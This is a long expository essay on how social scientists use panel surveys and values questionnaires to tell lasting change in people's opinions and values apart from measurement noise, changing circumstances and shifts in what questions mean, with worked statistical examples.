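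Researchers therefore have to add assumptions. One is that people are noisily rational, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because it would treat people's systematic errors as preferences. Other researchers model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the preferences. One could also look inside the decision process. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the variable names mean what they seem to mean. Asking people which of their choices were mistakes is easier, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the answers can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

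The most useful assumption for studying value drift is probably that the planner stayed the same between the two periods. Any change in behavior within a state then has to come from the reward function. The assumption is reasonable over a few months of a healthy adult's life but poor across a head injury, a bereavement or the onset of dementia. If someone orders in because they can no longer keep track of a recipe, a researcher using this assumption would conclude that they had stopped caring about home cooking.

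## Short survey panels and whether changed answers last

Most surveys record people's answers but very little about the circumstances in which they gave them, so an analyst can't compare answers given in similar states, such as on two calm evenings. If the survey is a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, the analyst can still check whether a changed answer lasts. Someone who gives a new answer once and then returns to the old one hasn't drifted.

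Two survey waves are too few to show whether a changed answer lasts. Someone who says "no" in 2006 and "yes" in 2008 may have changed their mind, misread the question on either occasion, or had an unusual week. Researchers repeat a question to measure error and to measure true change, as Smith and Stephenson noted in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, an early report on the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults. With only two answers per person, any switch could be error or true change.

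### Two models of an answer

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how a person arrives at an answer. Write y_t for the answer at wave t and v_t for whatever is new at that wave, such as a news story, a conversation or a slip. Then

- settled dispositions: y_t = U + v_t
- active updating: y_t = y_(t−1) + v_t

In the settled dispositions model, each person has a baseline, U, acquired before the study began. New influences can push an answer away from U, but their effect is gone by the next wave. In the active updating model, each new influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer. For example, the GSS asks whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. A man who starts to agree after his sister goes back to work, and still agrees years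 later, fits the active updating model. A man who agrees only because he saw a touching film that week fits the settled dispositions model.

Someone is "settled" here if their answers vary around a fixed average, however inconsistent the answers are. This includes someone with no opinion who guesses every time. Any lasting change counts as "updating", even one made for bad reasons rather than through learning.

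### Why three waves are enough

If the settled model is right, a person's first two answers are equally good readings of U, and the best prediction of the third gives them equal weight. If the updating model is right, the second answer already contains everything useful in the first, which an analyst can ignore. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁.

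β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from wave 2. Let V be the variance of people's baselines and e the variance of the temporary influences. Under the settled model, the regression gives each earlier answer a weight of V/(2V + e), so a noisier question lowers β but leaves φ at 0.5. Under pure updating without measurement error, wave 2 gets a weight of 1 and wave 1 gets 0, so φ is 1.

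For a yes/no question the same test needs only counting. Suppose a person with a settled disposition says "yes" with probability p at every wave, independently each time. Then

P(no, yes, yes) = (1 − p) × p × p = P(yes, no, yes),

and likewise P(yes, no, no) = P(no, yes, no). Among settled people who switch between waves 1 and 2, half will therefore repeat the new answer at wave 3 and half will go back. This is true for any p, so it also holds for a population in which p differs from person to person. An analyst can count the people who switched and see whether more than half of them stayed switched.

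### What the General Social Survey panels showed

Kiley and Vaisey applied the φ test to 183 items from the three GSS panels of 2006 to 2014, each with three waves about two years apart. The items covered opinions on politics, race, gender and religion, and behavior such as going to church or bars. For each item they compared a model with φ free to vary against one with φ fixed at 0.5, using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters.

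For 75 items, about 40%, the comparison favored the fixed version, so those items gave no evidence of updating. Most of the 183 estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. This means that for a typical item, a person's answer from two years earlier predicted their current answer only slightly better than their answer from four years earlier did.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating in a period when leading politicians of both parties were announcing support for same-sex marriage. Party affiliation updated more than any other political item, but people over 30 showed no lasting change in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. Questions about race and gender mostly showed little updating, but for different reasons. For some of the race items, β was so low that neither earlier answer predicted the third, so a φ near 0.5 is little evidence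 of whether people had a settled view.

Age mattered less than theories of an impressionable youth predict. Of the 108 items with some evidence of updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age. Younger respondents updated more on most of those, but older respondents updated more on eight, including whether aging parents should live with their children. People may not form a firm view on that until they have an aging parent.

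### Eighteen people or thirty-seven

A φ above 0.5 can reflect persistent change in only a few people. Kiley and Vaisey give the example of a question on whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Its φ of 0.62 is higher than that of three-quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered at all three waves, 257 changed their answer between waves 1 and 2, and 147 of those gave the new answer again at wave 3. Chance alone would have produced about 129. Kiley and Vaisey count the excess 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of persistent change.

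The excess is smaller than the number of people who would have had to change. Suppose that m of the 257 changed permanently and always gave the new answer afterwards, while the rest were effectively flipping coins. Then

m + (257 − m)/2 = 147,

which gives m = 37.

| | Changed between waves 1 and 2 | Kept the new answer at wave 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent changers | 37 | 37 |
| Coin-flippers | 220 | 110 |
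| Total | 257 | 147 |

The two figures differ because a coin-flipper keeps the new answer half the time, so replacing one with a permanent changer adds only half a person to the expected number of keepers. An excess over chance of 18 or so therefore requires about 37 permanent changers. Unlike the excess, that estimate depends on the assumed mixture of coin-flippers and permanent changers being right. If permanent changers fail to repeat the new answer at wave 3 one time in ten, for example, the estimate rises to 46.

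Sampling error matters more than either adjustment. The 95% confidence interval for the share who kept the new answer is 51% to 63%, which implies between 6 and 68 permanent changers, or 0.3% to 3% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that persistent changers make up less than 1% of the sample for most items and never more than 5%. The mixture would roughly double those limits, at least for yes/no items, but persistent changers would still be a small minority.

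On other abortion questions, it is unclear whether anyone changed their answer permanently. In *Nobody (really) changes*, Kiley reports that 424 of 2,297 people changed their answer on abortion "for any reason" between the first two waves. Of those, 227 kept the new answer, compared with the 212 expected if no one had changed permanently. The confidence interval for the share who kept it, 48.7% to 58.2%, includes 50%.

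Hill and Kriesi split people up this way in their 2001 paper, *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*. They extended a 1964 model by the political scientist Philip Converse, which divided the public into people with perfectly stable opinions and people who answer at random. Hill and Kriesi added a third group, "durable changers", who switch sides or form an opinion exactly once. They fitted the model to four waves of Swiss answers about six policies on cars and pollution, such as speed limits and fuel taxes. Depending on the policy, 2% to 8% of respondents were durable changers and 39% to 58% vacillated. The Swiss were debating these policies in public at the time, so lasting changes were probably more common than they would be on a typical GSS item.

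### A second test and two other countries

The φ test uses only part of the data. It gets almost no information about updating from someone who gives the same answer at waves 1 and 2 and a different one at wave 3. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, therefore used structural equation models, which are fitted to all the means, variances and covariances of the three waves at once. In the settled version, a fixed personal component links a person's answers. The updating version adds a direct path from each answer to the next.

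Each item in each panel counted as a separate dataset, for a total of 536 item-panels. A settled model fitted best in 71% of them and an updating model in 16%, while the remaining 13% were too close to call. Among items that appeared in all three panels, the settled model fitted best every time for 69 items, and the updating model did so for only three: reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun in the home. The gun result is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the home until someone gets rid of it, so a changed answer should last.

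The rise from 40% of items to 71% of item-panels makes the case for settled dispositions look stronger than it is. Kiley and Vaisey had pooled the three panels, so lasting change in any one of them could lead the analysis to favor updating for the whole item. Splitting the panels removes that effect but makes each dataset much smaller, so rare changes are easier to miss. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge this for items such as church attendance, where updating appeared in some panels and not others. They also say that neither method can measure what share of people updated.

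Similar results have come from Europe. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, ran the φ test on 47 items with about 400 Germans and found even less updating than in the United States, though their waves were only two to three months apart. In the Netherlands, *Socialized to (Dis)trust?* (2025) compared the two models on trust in politics and other institutions, and found that adults' trust had settled while secondary-school pupils were still updating theirs. That fits Kiley and Vaisey's view that most people form their dispositions before they are old enough for adult surveys, although later research with longer panels has cast doubt on how settled adults are.

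### How many changed, and who

Counting switches works best when changes in both directions roughly cancel out. Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data*, a draft they later revised with a third author, list every sequence of answers to two GSS questions, one on whether marijuana should be legal and one on whether abortion should be legal for any reason.

| Answers at waves 1, 2 and 3 | Marijuana | Abortion |
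|---|---|---|
| No, no, no | 869 | 972 |
| No, no, yes | 153 | 115 |
| No, yes, no | 75 | 101 |
| Yes, no, no | 65 | 118 |
| No, yes, yes | 115 | 115 |
| Yes, no, yes | 71 | 99 |
| Yes, yes, no | 54 | 91 |
| Yes, yes, yes | 746 | 733 |
| Total | 2,148 | 2,344 |

The abortion column looks much as the settled model predicts. The three sequences with a single "yes" are about equally common, as are the three with a single "no". In the marijuana column, by contrast, "no, no, yes" is more than twice as common as "yes, no, no", and support among these same people rose from 44% to 46% to 51%.

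Yet the counting test gives almost the same result for marijuana and abortion. On marijuana, 326 people changed their answer between the first two waves and 180 kept the new one, 17 more than half. On abortion, 433 changed and 233 kept the new answer, also about 17 more than half. The test misses the 153 people who switched to supporting legalization only at wave 3, because their first two answers agree. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that the φ equation has a related limitation, because the constant α absorbs the shift when the whole population moves in one direction.

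This matters for their conclusion about marijuana. They found only weak updating and inferred that support had grown mainly because younger generations were replacing older ones. But the table follows the same people throughout, and their support still rose by seven points in four years. National support rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% within ten years, so individuals changing their answers could account for about half of that rise or more. The settled model could explain the seven points as a temporary surge at wave 3, but that is hard to believe because the three panels reached their third wave in three different years, while national support kept growing.

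Vaisey and Keskintürk used simulations to estimate how many people had changed. They assumed that each person has a position on a continuous scale and says "yes" above some point on it. They then varied the share of people who move, how far they move and in which direction, adding a realistic amount of measurement error. They simulated each of the resulting 2,100 scenarios 1,000 times to see which came closest to the observed table. For marijuana, the best match had 25% of people moving towards legalization by 0.9 standard deviations. The next best matches had 25% to 35% moving by 0.7 to 1 standard deviations.

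These shares are far larger than the 1% or 2% that the counting test suggests, partly because the simulation counts shifts in position that don't change a person's answer. Someone who moves from firmly to mildly against legalization has changed in the simulation but still says "no" to the interviewer. The simulation also includes people whose positions moved between waves 2 and 3.

For abortion, the simulations did little to narrow down how many people changed. Scenarios in which anywhere from 10% to 100% of people changed fit about equally well, as long as similar numbers moved in each direction. Answers that look stable therefore don't rule out a good deal of change.

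In the published version, *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) are more cautious about marijuana too. They ran a million simulations, allowing reliability to vary, and could still estimate the direction of change. In the typical well-fitting scenario, 82% of those who changed moved towards legalization. The number of people who changed was much less certain, because a few yes/no answers per person can't separate it from the size of the change. For example, the average moves by 0.25 standard deviations whether a quarter of people move by one standard deviation or everybody moves by a quarter of one.

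The same trade-off affects how one should read a low φ. Suppose that everyone's true position shifts permanently between waves, in a random direction and typically by about a third of a standard deviation, so that the variance of the shifts is q = 0.1. Let the true positions at wave 1 have variance V = 1 and the measurement error have variance e = 0.3. The regression then gives

φ = (Ve + qV + qe) / (2Ve + qV + qe) = 0.43/0.73 = 0.59.

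Most GSS items had a φ between 0.5 and 0.6. Values in this range could result from a few people changing a lot or from everyone changing a little on a noisily measured question. Kiley and Vaisey allow for both possibilities when they describe updating as infrequent *or* small, but the title of Kiley's post, "Nobody (really) changes", does not.

Identifying the individuals who changed is harder still. In the rape example, 147 people gave one answer at wave 1 and the other at waves 2 and 3. The mixture implies that 37 of them had changed permanently, but because all 147 share this pattern, we can't tell from their answers which 37. Even if the group estimate is reasonable, anyone in the group has only about a one-in-four chance of being a permanent changer.

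Vaisey and Keskintürk simulated people whose true changes they knew, then tried to classify them from their answers. For the abortion question, they correctly identified 21% of those who had changed and 83% of those who hadn't. If 250 people in 1,000 had changed, a classifier with that accuracy would flag about 51 of them as changed, along with 129 who hadn't. Of the people flagged, 28% would have changed, barely more than the 25% expected from picking at random.

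Keskintürk and colleagues used a different classification rule and did somewhat better. They identified 36% of the true changers on abortion, 43% on marijuana, and 61% on immigration spending, a question that 213 people had answered 17 times. However, they already knew how many people had changed, which an analyst of real data would not. Three yes/no answers are little help to anyone, such as a carer or an assistant, who wants to know whether a particular person's values have drifted.

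### When the president changes

Even a perfect measure of persistence wouldn't be a measure of value change. The item with the highest φ of all 183 asks how much confidence people have in the leadership of the executive branch of the federal government. Kiley and Vaisey split the estimate by panel:

| Panel | President at each wave | φ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | Bush, Bush, Obama | not informative | 0.10 |
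| 2008–2012 | Bush, Obama, Obama | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 2010–2014 | Obama, Obama, Obama | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The answers in the middle panel fit the updating model almost perfectly, but voters whose values never changed could produce the same pattern. If every voter trusted the executive branch only when their own party held the White House, Republicans would have confidence in it in 2008 and none in 2010 or 2012, and Democrats would show the reverse. Wave 2 would then predict wave 3, and wave 1 would add nothing, so φ would be close to 1.

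The other two panels fit the same rule. When the president stays the same throughout, answers hover around a baseline and φ falls back towards 0.5. When the president changes just before wave 3, the earlier answers stop being a guide. (If everyone followed the rule strictly, they would predict the *opposite* answer and β would be negative. Some people presumably trust or distrust every administration, which would pull β back up towards zero.)

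If these answers reflect state-dependent values, the state is the president's party. It changed once and stayed changed, and so did the answers. The three panels had ended by 2014, before the White House next changed hands, so they don't cover a return to the earlier state. If they had continued and shown confidence swapping back under the next Republican president, that would have been real evidence for a fixed rule linking confidence to the president's party.

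Kiley and Vaisey say that such questions have a "changing referent", and they give other examples. Whether people think the government spends too much on something depends partly on how much it is spending at the time. People's views of their own finances and job prospects shifted during the Great Recession, which began partway through the study. A person can give a lasting new answer to any of these questions and still want what they wanted before.

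Behavior can persist for outside reasons too. Someone who starts going to church may make friends there who make it easier to keep going. Kiley and Vaisey think such supports explain why public behavior updates more than private opinion does. Continued attendance therefore doesn't show whether the person also came to care more about religion.

The gay-rights items are better candidates for value drift because the questions' meaning stayed much the same. Even for these items, the φ test can't rule out that people dropped a false belief about same-sex couples while keeping the same values.

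### Real influences that look like noise

The reverse mistake is to dismiss a φ of 0.5 as error around a fixed opinion. Suppose a survey asks the person from the delivery example, every two years, whether they would rather cook or order in tonight. With the original calendar, they say "order" 30% of the time. Their answer changes between any two waves with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, and half of those changes last into the third wave. An analyst would see a settled disposition and a lot of measurement error, but some of that apparent error comes from the person's calendar.

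Vaisey and Kiley accept that their method can't separate short-lived influences from careless answers or guesses. This does little harm when the goal is to detect drift, since none of them lasts. But the method discards the information that would be most useful for predicting what a person will want on a busy evening.

Real changes of mind can look like random answers if they happen often enough. Kiley and Vaisey's method assumes that lasting changes are rare, so that someone who changes between waves 1 and 2 seldom changes back by wave 3. But if people sincerely switch sides on a yes/no question at random moments, once every six months on average, then after two years they are almost equally likely to be on either side. With waves two years apart, about half the people who changed between the first two waves would keep the new answer at the third, the same share as if they had answered at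 random.

More frequent waves would expose this. If the survey ran monthly, about 86% of those who had just changed would still hold the new view a month later. With gaps of two and a half months, about 72% would still hold it at the next wave. Silber and colleagues used gaps of roughly that length and found lasting changes on only four of their 47 items. With 400 respondents, they could easily have missed rare changes, but switching on this scale would have been hard to miss, so it probably doesn't explain why most survey answers look settled.

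## Long panels and questionnaires about personal values

The General Social Survey panels lasted four years, too short to show much of a change that takes ten, so they may have missed slow drift. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, looked for slow drift in 428 measures from six long-running panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Each measure covered 3 to 36 years, with 3 to 18 waves.

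Lersch's model gives each person a starting level and a straight line of their own:

y_it = (β₀ + a_i) + (β₁ + b_i) × year + e_it.

Here β₀ and β₁ are the average level and the average yearly change, a_i and b_i are person i's departures from those averages, and e_it is how far the person's answer was from their line that year. If everyone's line is flat, this is the settled dispositions model. The data favored sloping lines on 297 items and flat ones on 112, and were inconclusive on the other 19. The data never favored active updating in its original form, in which only the latest answer affects the next one.

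Much of this apparent reversal of Kiley and Vaisey's conclusion comes from how the results are presented. Kiley and Vaisey found some updating on about 60% of their items, against Lersch's 69%, and called it small. The changes Lersch found are also small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. On a five-point question with a standard deviation of one point, that is the average change if one person in fourteen moves up one point and nobody else moves.

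Long panels can detect such small changes because slope estimates quickly become more precise as the panel runs longer. The standard error of one person's yearly change is σ/√(Σ(t − t̄)²), where σ is the typical size of the passing influences and the sum runs over the dates of that person's answers. Three answers evenly spaced over four years give a sum of 8, and eleven annual answers give 110, which makes the slope almost four times as precise. Averaging the slopes of thousands of people makes even a tiny average trend detectable.

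Change is much harder to estimate for a single person. If passing influences and error make up 30% of the variance in answers, as is typical of these surveys, an estimate of one person's change over a decade has a standard error of about half a standard deviation, even with eleven annual answers. This may be why *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change* (2026), an analysis of the British Household Panel Study, found that modeling systematic change did little to improve predictions of answers that were not used to fit the model.

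### How much, instead of whether

Kiley and Vaisey later joined three colleagues in arguing that the whole contest between models had asked the wrong question. With enough people and enough years, some change will turn up on nearly any item. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, therefore measured how much of the variation in answers comes from people changing. They fitted Lersch's model to 609 items from seven panels, including the General Social Survey, and split the variance of each item into three parts:

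- V(D), the share explained by where each person stands at the midpoint of their own record;
- V(C), the extra share explained by letting each person move along their line;
- the remainder, which is error and passing influences.

Their measure is ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D)), the share of systematic variance that comes from change. The median across the 609 items was 0.094. Half the items fell between 0.053 and 0.139, and the highest reached 0.26. Stable differences usually accounted for 55% to 70% of the total variance, change for 3% to 8%, and the remainder for 22% to 37%. A later version of the paper, which covers 610 items and considers nonlinear change, reaches much the same conclusion.

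Edelmann and colleagues infer that change during adulthood is not the main reason why adults differ from one another. That is a fair reading, but it is easy to slide from there to the idea that individuals hardly move, and ω doesn't support that. Suppose people's midpoint positions have a standard deviation of 1, and that over the panel a typical person moves a total distance C, some up and some down. Many evenly spaced answers along a line of length C have a variance of C²/12, so

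ω = (C²/12) / (1 + C²/12).

| Typical total movement during the panel (standard deviations) | ω |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.25 |

A median ω of 0.094 corresponds to a typical movement of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is probably too high. With only three waves, the divisor is 6 instead of 12, which lowers the figure to 0.8. The model's lines are also fitted to the same answers they are then used to explain, so some of the movement is noise, which in the worst case roughly doubles V(C). Even after both corrections, a typical person moves by more than half a standard deviation. This is compatible with Lersch's 0.07 if most of the movement cancels out across people, for example because about as many people become more trusting as less trusting. Such changes can mostly be ignored when measuring whether the population is shifting, but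 they matter for predicting whether a particular person will feel the same in ten years.

About 6% of the items had an ω above 0.20, and these tended to concern particular leaders and parties, satisfaction with life, or the respondent's current finances. Religious identification, gender roles and civil liberties were near the bottom. So the items near the top are largely those whose subject itself changes, like confidence in the executive branch. The model sorts variance only by its shape over time, so it can't identify causes. It counts the effect of a lasting promotion in V(C), along with lasting changes in values, but counts a value that someone adopts for eight years and then drops mostly in the remainder.

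The measure is more useful for comparing groups. ω was lower among college graduates than non-graduates on more than 80% of the General Social Survey items. When people were asked to place themselves between liberal and conservative, it was almost four times as high among non-graduates. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may crystallize people's views, but warn that the groups also differ in age, class and much else.

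There is a more radical objection to reading V(D) as evidence of settled dispositions. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, prove that data generated by fixed baselines can always come from a process in which nobody has a baseline at all. With baselines and passing influences of equal variance, the twin of the settled model is

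y_n = ((n − 1)/n) × (average of all earlier answers) + √(1 + 1/n) × v_n.

In the twin model, everyone starts out the same. The first answer is random, and each later answer depends on the average of the earlier ones, so chance differences in early answers become lasting differences between people. Any given sequence of answers has the same probability under both models, so no statistical test on the panel can tell them apart. The probabilities match because the twin model generates each answer from what would be the best forecast under the settled model, which is the average of the person's earlier answers, pulled a little towards the population average.

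A flat line shows that a person's answers have an anchor, but not whether the anchor was there from the start or built up from the person's own past. The twin is a sound warning about this, although it is hard to believe literally for survey answers, because a misheard question would have to influence what the respondent thinks for the rest of their life.

### Schwartz's values and two kinds of stability

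Most of the items so far concern opinions, which might change while the values behind them stay the same. Psychologists who study values directly mostly use Shalom Schwartz's framework, which distinguishes ten values: universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. They are arranged in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. The circle is divided into four broader groups. Self-transcendence (care for others) is opposite self-enhancement (status and success), and openness to change is opposite conservation (order, tradition and safety).

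*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes Schwartz's two questionnaires. In the older Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms from −1, "opposed to my values", to 7, "of supreme importance". The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes imaginary people, such as a woman to whom being very successful is important, and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. Researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each score, because some people rate everything as important. The adjusted scores show the person's relative priorities, so one value's score can rise only if another's falls.

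Panels can show rank-order stability, which is the correlation between people's scores at two dates, without showing stability in the average score, and vice versa. If everyone comes to value security by one point more, the correlation is perfect, though the average has risen. If half the sample moves up a point and half moves down, the average stays the same but the correlation drops. Misread questions also lower the correlation, even if nobody has changed, so a single coefficient is hard to interpret.

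A panel with many waves avoids this problem. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven waves between 2008 and 2020. The correlations below are averaged over nine values.

| Years between the two answers | Average rank-order correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 and 0.549 |
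| 2 | 0.529 and 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.525 and 0.525 |
| 12 | 0.441 |

Almost all of the shortfall from 1 appears within the first year, and the correlation falls by only another 0.1 over the next eleven. Drift can't plausibly be so fast in the first year and so slow afterwards, so the early drop must come mainly from measurement error and from states that pass within months. The slow decline afterwards could be drift. Extending that decline back to an interval of zero gives a correlation of about 0.55, so the lasting part of people's priorities correlates at roughly 0.44/0.55 = 0.8 over twelve years. This means that the typical person shifts relative to others by about √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or 0.6 standard deviations, which is close to the lower figures implied by ω, even though those come from different questions and a different method.

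Leijen and colleagues also compared generations. The average correlation across twelve years was 0.47 among baby boomers and 0.34 among Millennials, who were at most 28 when the study began. Millennials also changed most on average. Their rating of "an exciting life" fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, relative to their other values, while security, universalism, benevolence and self-direction rose. But the sample included only 106 Millennials, and it was limited to people who answered all seven waves, 24% of the original respondents. People who stay in a survey for twelve years may well have steadier values than those who leave.

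Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analyzed everyone in the same panel aged 25 to 70 with at least one usable wave, 10,860 people. Over eleven years, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. They write that the variance divides almost equally between differences among people and "value change within individuals", but the second half also includes response errors and passing moods. In their breakdown, individual trends over time account for only 1% to 2% of the variance.

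The two Dutch studies disagree about several values. Leijen and colleagues found no change in achievement or hedonism, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu found a fall in the first and a slight rise in the second. The samples and models differ, but so do the values themselves. The panel uses an older list of terms by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, which researchers have to sort into Schwartz's categories, and the two teams sorted it differently:

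| Term | Leijen and colleagues | Smallenbroek and Stanciu |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Self-direction | Universalism |
| Wisdom | Universalism | Self-direction |
| A world of beauty | Universalism | Stimulation |
| Social recognition | Power | Achievement |

Anyone who reads that "self-direction rose" in the Netherlands should first ask which words went into it.

Other panels give a similar picture of modest average change:

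| Study | People | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milfont and colleagues | 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 | 3 years | Priorities highly stable, except conservation among women, where stability peaked at age 50 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | 242 German peace activists, aged 28 on average at the start | 18 years | Conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale; openness dipped and came back |
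| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 young adults aged 20 to 28 | 8 years | Rank-order correlations of 0.69, then 0.77, over successive four-year gaps |
| Adolescent study | 465 high-school students aged 15 to 18 | 3 years | Power over others and concern for nature rose; benevolence, stimulation and hedonism fell |

The first row comes from Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, the third from Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, and the last from *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*. The young adults' correlations over four years are well above the Dutch sample's over one year. People in their twenties are unlikely to have more settled values than a sample with an average age of 50, so the gap probably reflects better measurement in the young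 adults' study. The Dutch study measured two of its nine values with a single term each.

The activists' average openness score fell from 4.76 at about age 28 to 4.58 ten years later, then returned to 4.76 by their mid-forties. A study that stopped after ten years would have reported a lasting decline. The return fits a fixed rule linking values to circumstances, in this case a decade of small children and early careers, better than it fits drift. However, the average could also have recovered because different people moved in different directions.

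None of these panels can fully separate the effect of getting older from the effect of changing times. Age equals the calendar year minus the year of birth, so if one adds k to a value for each year of age, subtracts k for each calendar year and adds k for each later year of birth, the three terms cancel and every prediction stays the same. Following the same people doesn't help, since each of them ages exactly one year per year. Leijen and colleagues found that Millennials valued hedonism more than older people did and that no generation's hedonism changed in twelve years. They read this as a difference between generations, but it could equally be a decline with age that was offset by Dutch culture becoming more hedonistic. Smallenbroek and Stanciu tried to limit the problem by leaving out the pandemic and controlling for unemployment and economic growth, which works to the extent that the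 times affect values through the economy. Fosse (2023), in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, describes an older and more modest approach, which compares trends within generations with trends between them instead of trying to separate the effects of age, calendar year and birth year.

### What a life event shows

Life events are often the obvious explanation when values change, but they are also where lasting changes in values are hardest to separate from lasting changes in circumstances. In Smallenbroek and colleagues' second panel, a national German one that ran for 26 years, conservation scores rose with age. The panel's questions were not designed for Schwartz's framework, so the researchers had to score conservation from how important people found a happy partnership and having children. Participants were 21 on average at the start. Many will have become parents during the study, and parents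 would be expected to rate having children as more important than they did at 21.

Such a parent may not have drifted, because they may always have followed a fixed rule of putting their children first if they had any. Researchers can't use the survey to test this, since parents never return to the childless state. Retirement raises the same problem. Grunwald, Damman and Henkens (2022), in *Does retirement change what individuals value in life?*, suggest that retirement may lead people to reconsider what matters because it puts them in new social settings. But the new settings are a change of state, and most retirees stay in them.

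There is also an earlier question, which is whether the event caused the change at all. People who marry at 27 might have become more conservative between 25 and 30 anyway. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, tackles this with four long panels from Germany, Switzerland and Britain, 40 political outcomes and six events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. The design is difference-in-differences:

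effect = (average change among people who had the event) − (average change among comparable people who had not).

Subtracting the change among comparable non-parents from the change among new parents removes the effect of anything that moved everybody, such as an election. Finding a comparable group is hard because people have their first child in different years, and a crude analysis ends up using earlier parents as the comparison group for later ones. Keskintürk instead took each year's new parents separately, measured their change from the last wave before the birth, and compared it with the change among people who were not parents, weighted to match on sex, age, birth cohort, education and migration background. The estimate is the average over all the groups.

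The effects were tiny, with a median of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 240 combinations of event and outcome. Only seven exceeded 0.05. Forty-three were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about twelve, so life events do have some effect, but the median was only 0.03 even among the significant results. A first job stood out, shifting attitudes to immigration by 0.08 to 0.10 and lowering trust in other people, mostly among those who started work early or had little interest in politics.

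The same people's answers changed far more than this overall. When Keskintürk fitted a line to each person's answers, the median change was 0.14, and a third of the lines changed by more than 0.25. Part of that is noise, which exaggerates the change when a line is fitted to only a few answers. The six events don't explain the rest on average, but Keskintürk points out that the average may hide some of their influence. If a first child makes one parent want a bigger state and another want lower taxes, the two changes cancel out. Personality research gives some reason to expect such differences between people. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (2026) notes that people tend to become more agreeable and conscientious until about age 30, and that the timing varies between cultures along with the timing of jobs and families, but that many individuals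 depart from the trend.

A well-chosen comparison group can thus show that an event changed people's answers, but not that it changed their values, because new parents could differ from the childless either way. A state that ends could separate the two explanations, as with the back condition that clears up. If people want more generous unemployment benefits after losing a job, researchers can check whether they still want them after a few years back at work. Even if they do, they may only have learned how easily a job disappears, which is a change in belief.

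The household panels include many people who lost a job and found another, but Keskintürk's main analysis can't use them to tell value drift from state-dependent values. It treats every event as permanent, so anyone who has been unemployed counts as affected in all later waves. This suits a study of lasting effects, but it pools people who are out of work with people who have long been back in work, and comparing those two groups would be most informative here.

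### When the question changes its meaning

A third possibility is that neither the person's values nor their circumstances have changed, and they now understand the question differently. "Family security" may suggest a locked front door to a student and a pension to a 50-year-old. Or people may become more sparing with the top of the scale. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's account of the New Zealand study has respondents' ratings of all four groups of values falling over three years. Since the four cover the whole circle, people had either come to care less about everything or started giving lower numbers, and the second seems likelier. (Leijen and colleagues summarize the same study as showing a *rise* in self-transcendence and conservation, perhaps because older respondents scored higher on both.)

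Subtracting each person's average rating removes a general shift of this sort. For changes in the meaning of particular words, researchers test measurement invariance, which is the requirement that the same underlying value produces the same answers at every date. They write each answer as

answer to item j = τ_j + λ_j × value + error,

where τ_j, the intercept, is how high people rate the item at a given level of the value, and λ_j, the loading, is how closely the item follows the value. The test forces both to be equal across waves and checks whether the model still fits. Equal loadings allow researchers to compare how values relate to other things over time. To compare averages, they need equal intercepts too.

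Suppose the Dutch come to hear "obedient" as servile and rate it 0.6 points lower, while their ratings of "polite" and "proper" stay the same. The conformity score, which averages the three, drops by 0.2. The test should detect this because only one of the three intercepts has moved. If all three words start to sound old-fashioned and each rating drops by 0.6, the score also drops by 0.6, but the test detects nothing because a real loss of conformity would produce the same uniform drop. The test also works on the whole sample, so it would miss a few people who reinterpret a word, or many who do so in opposite directions.

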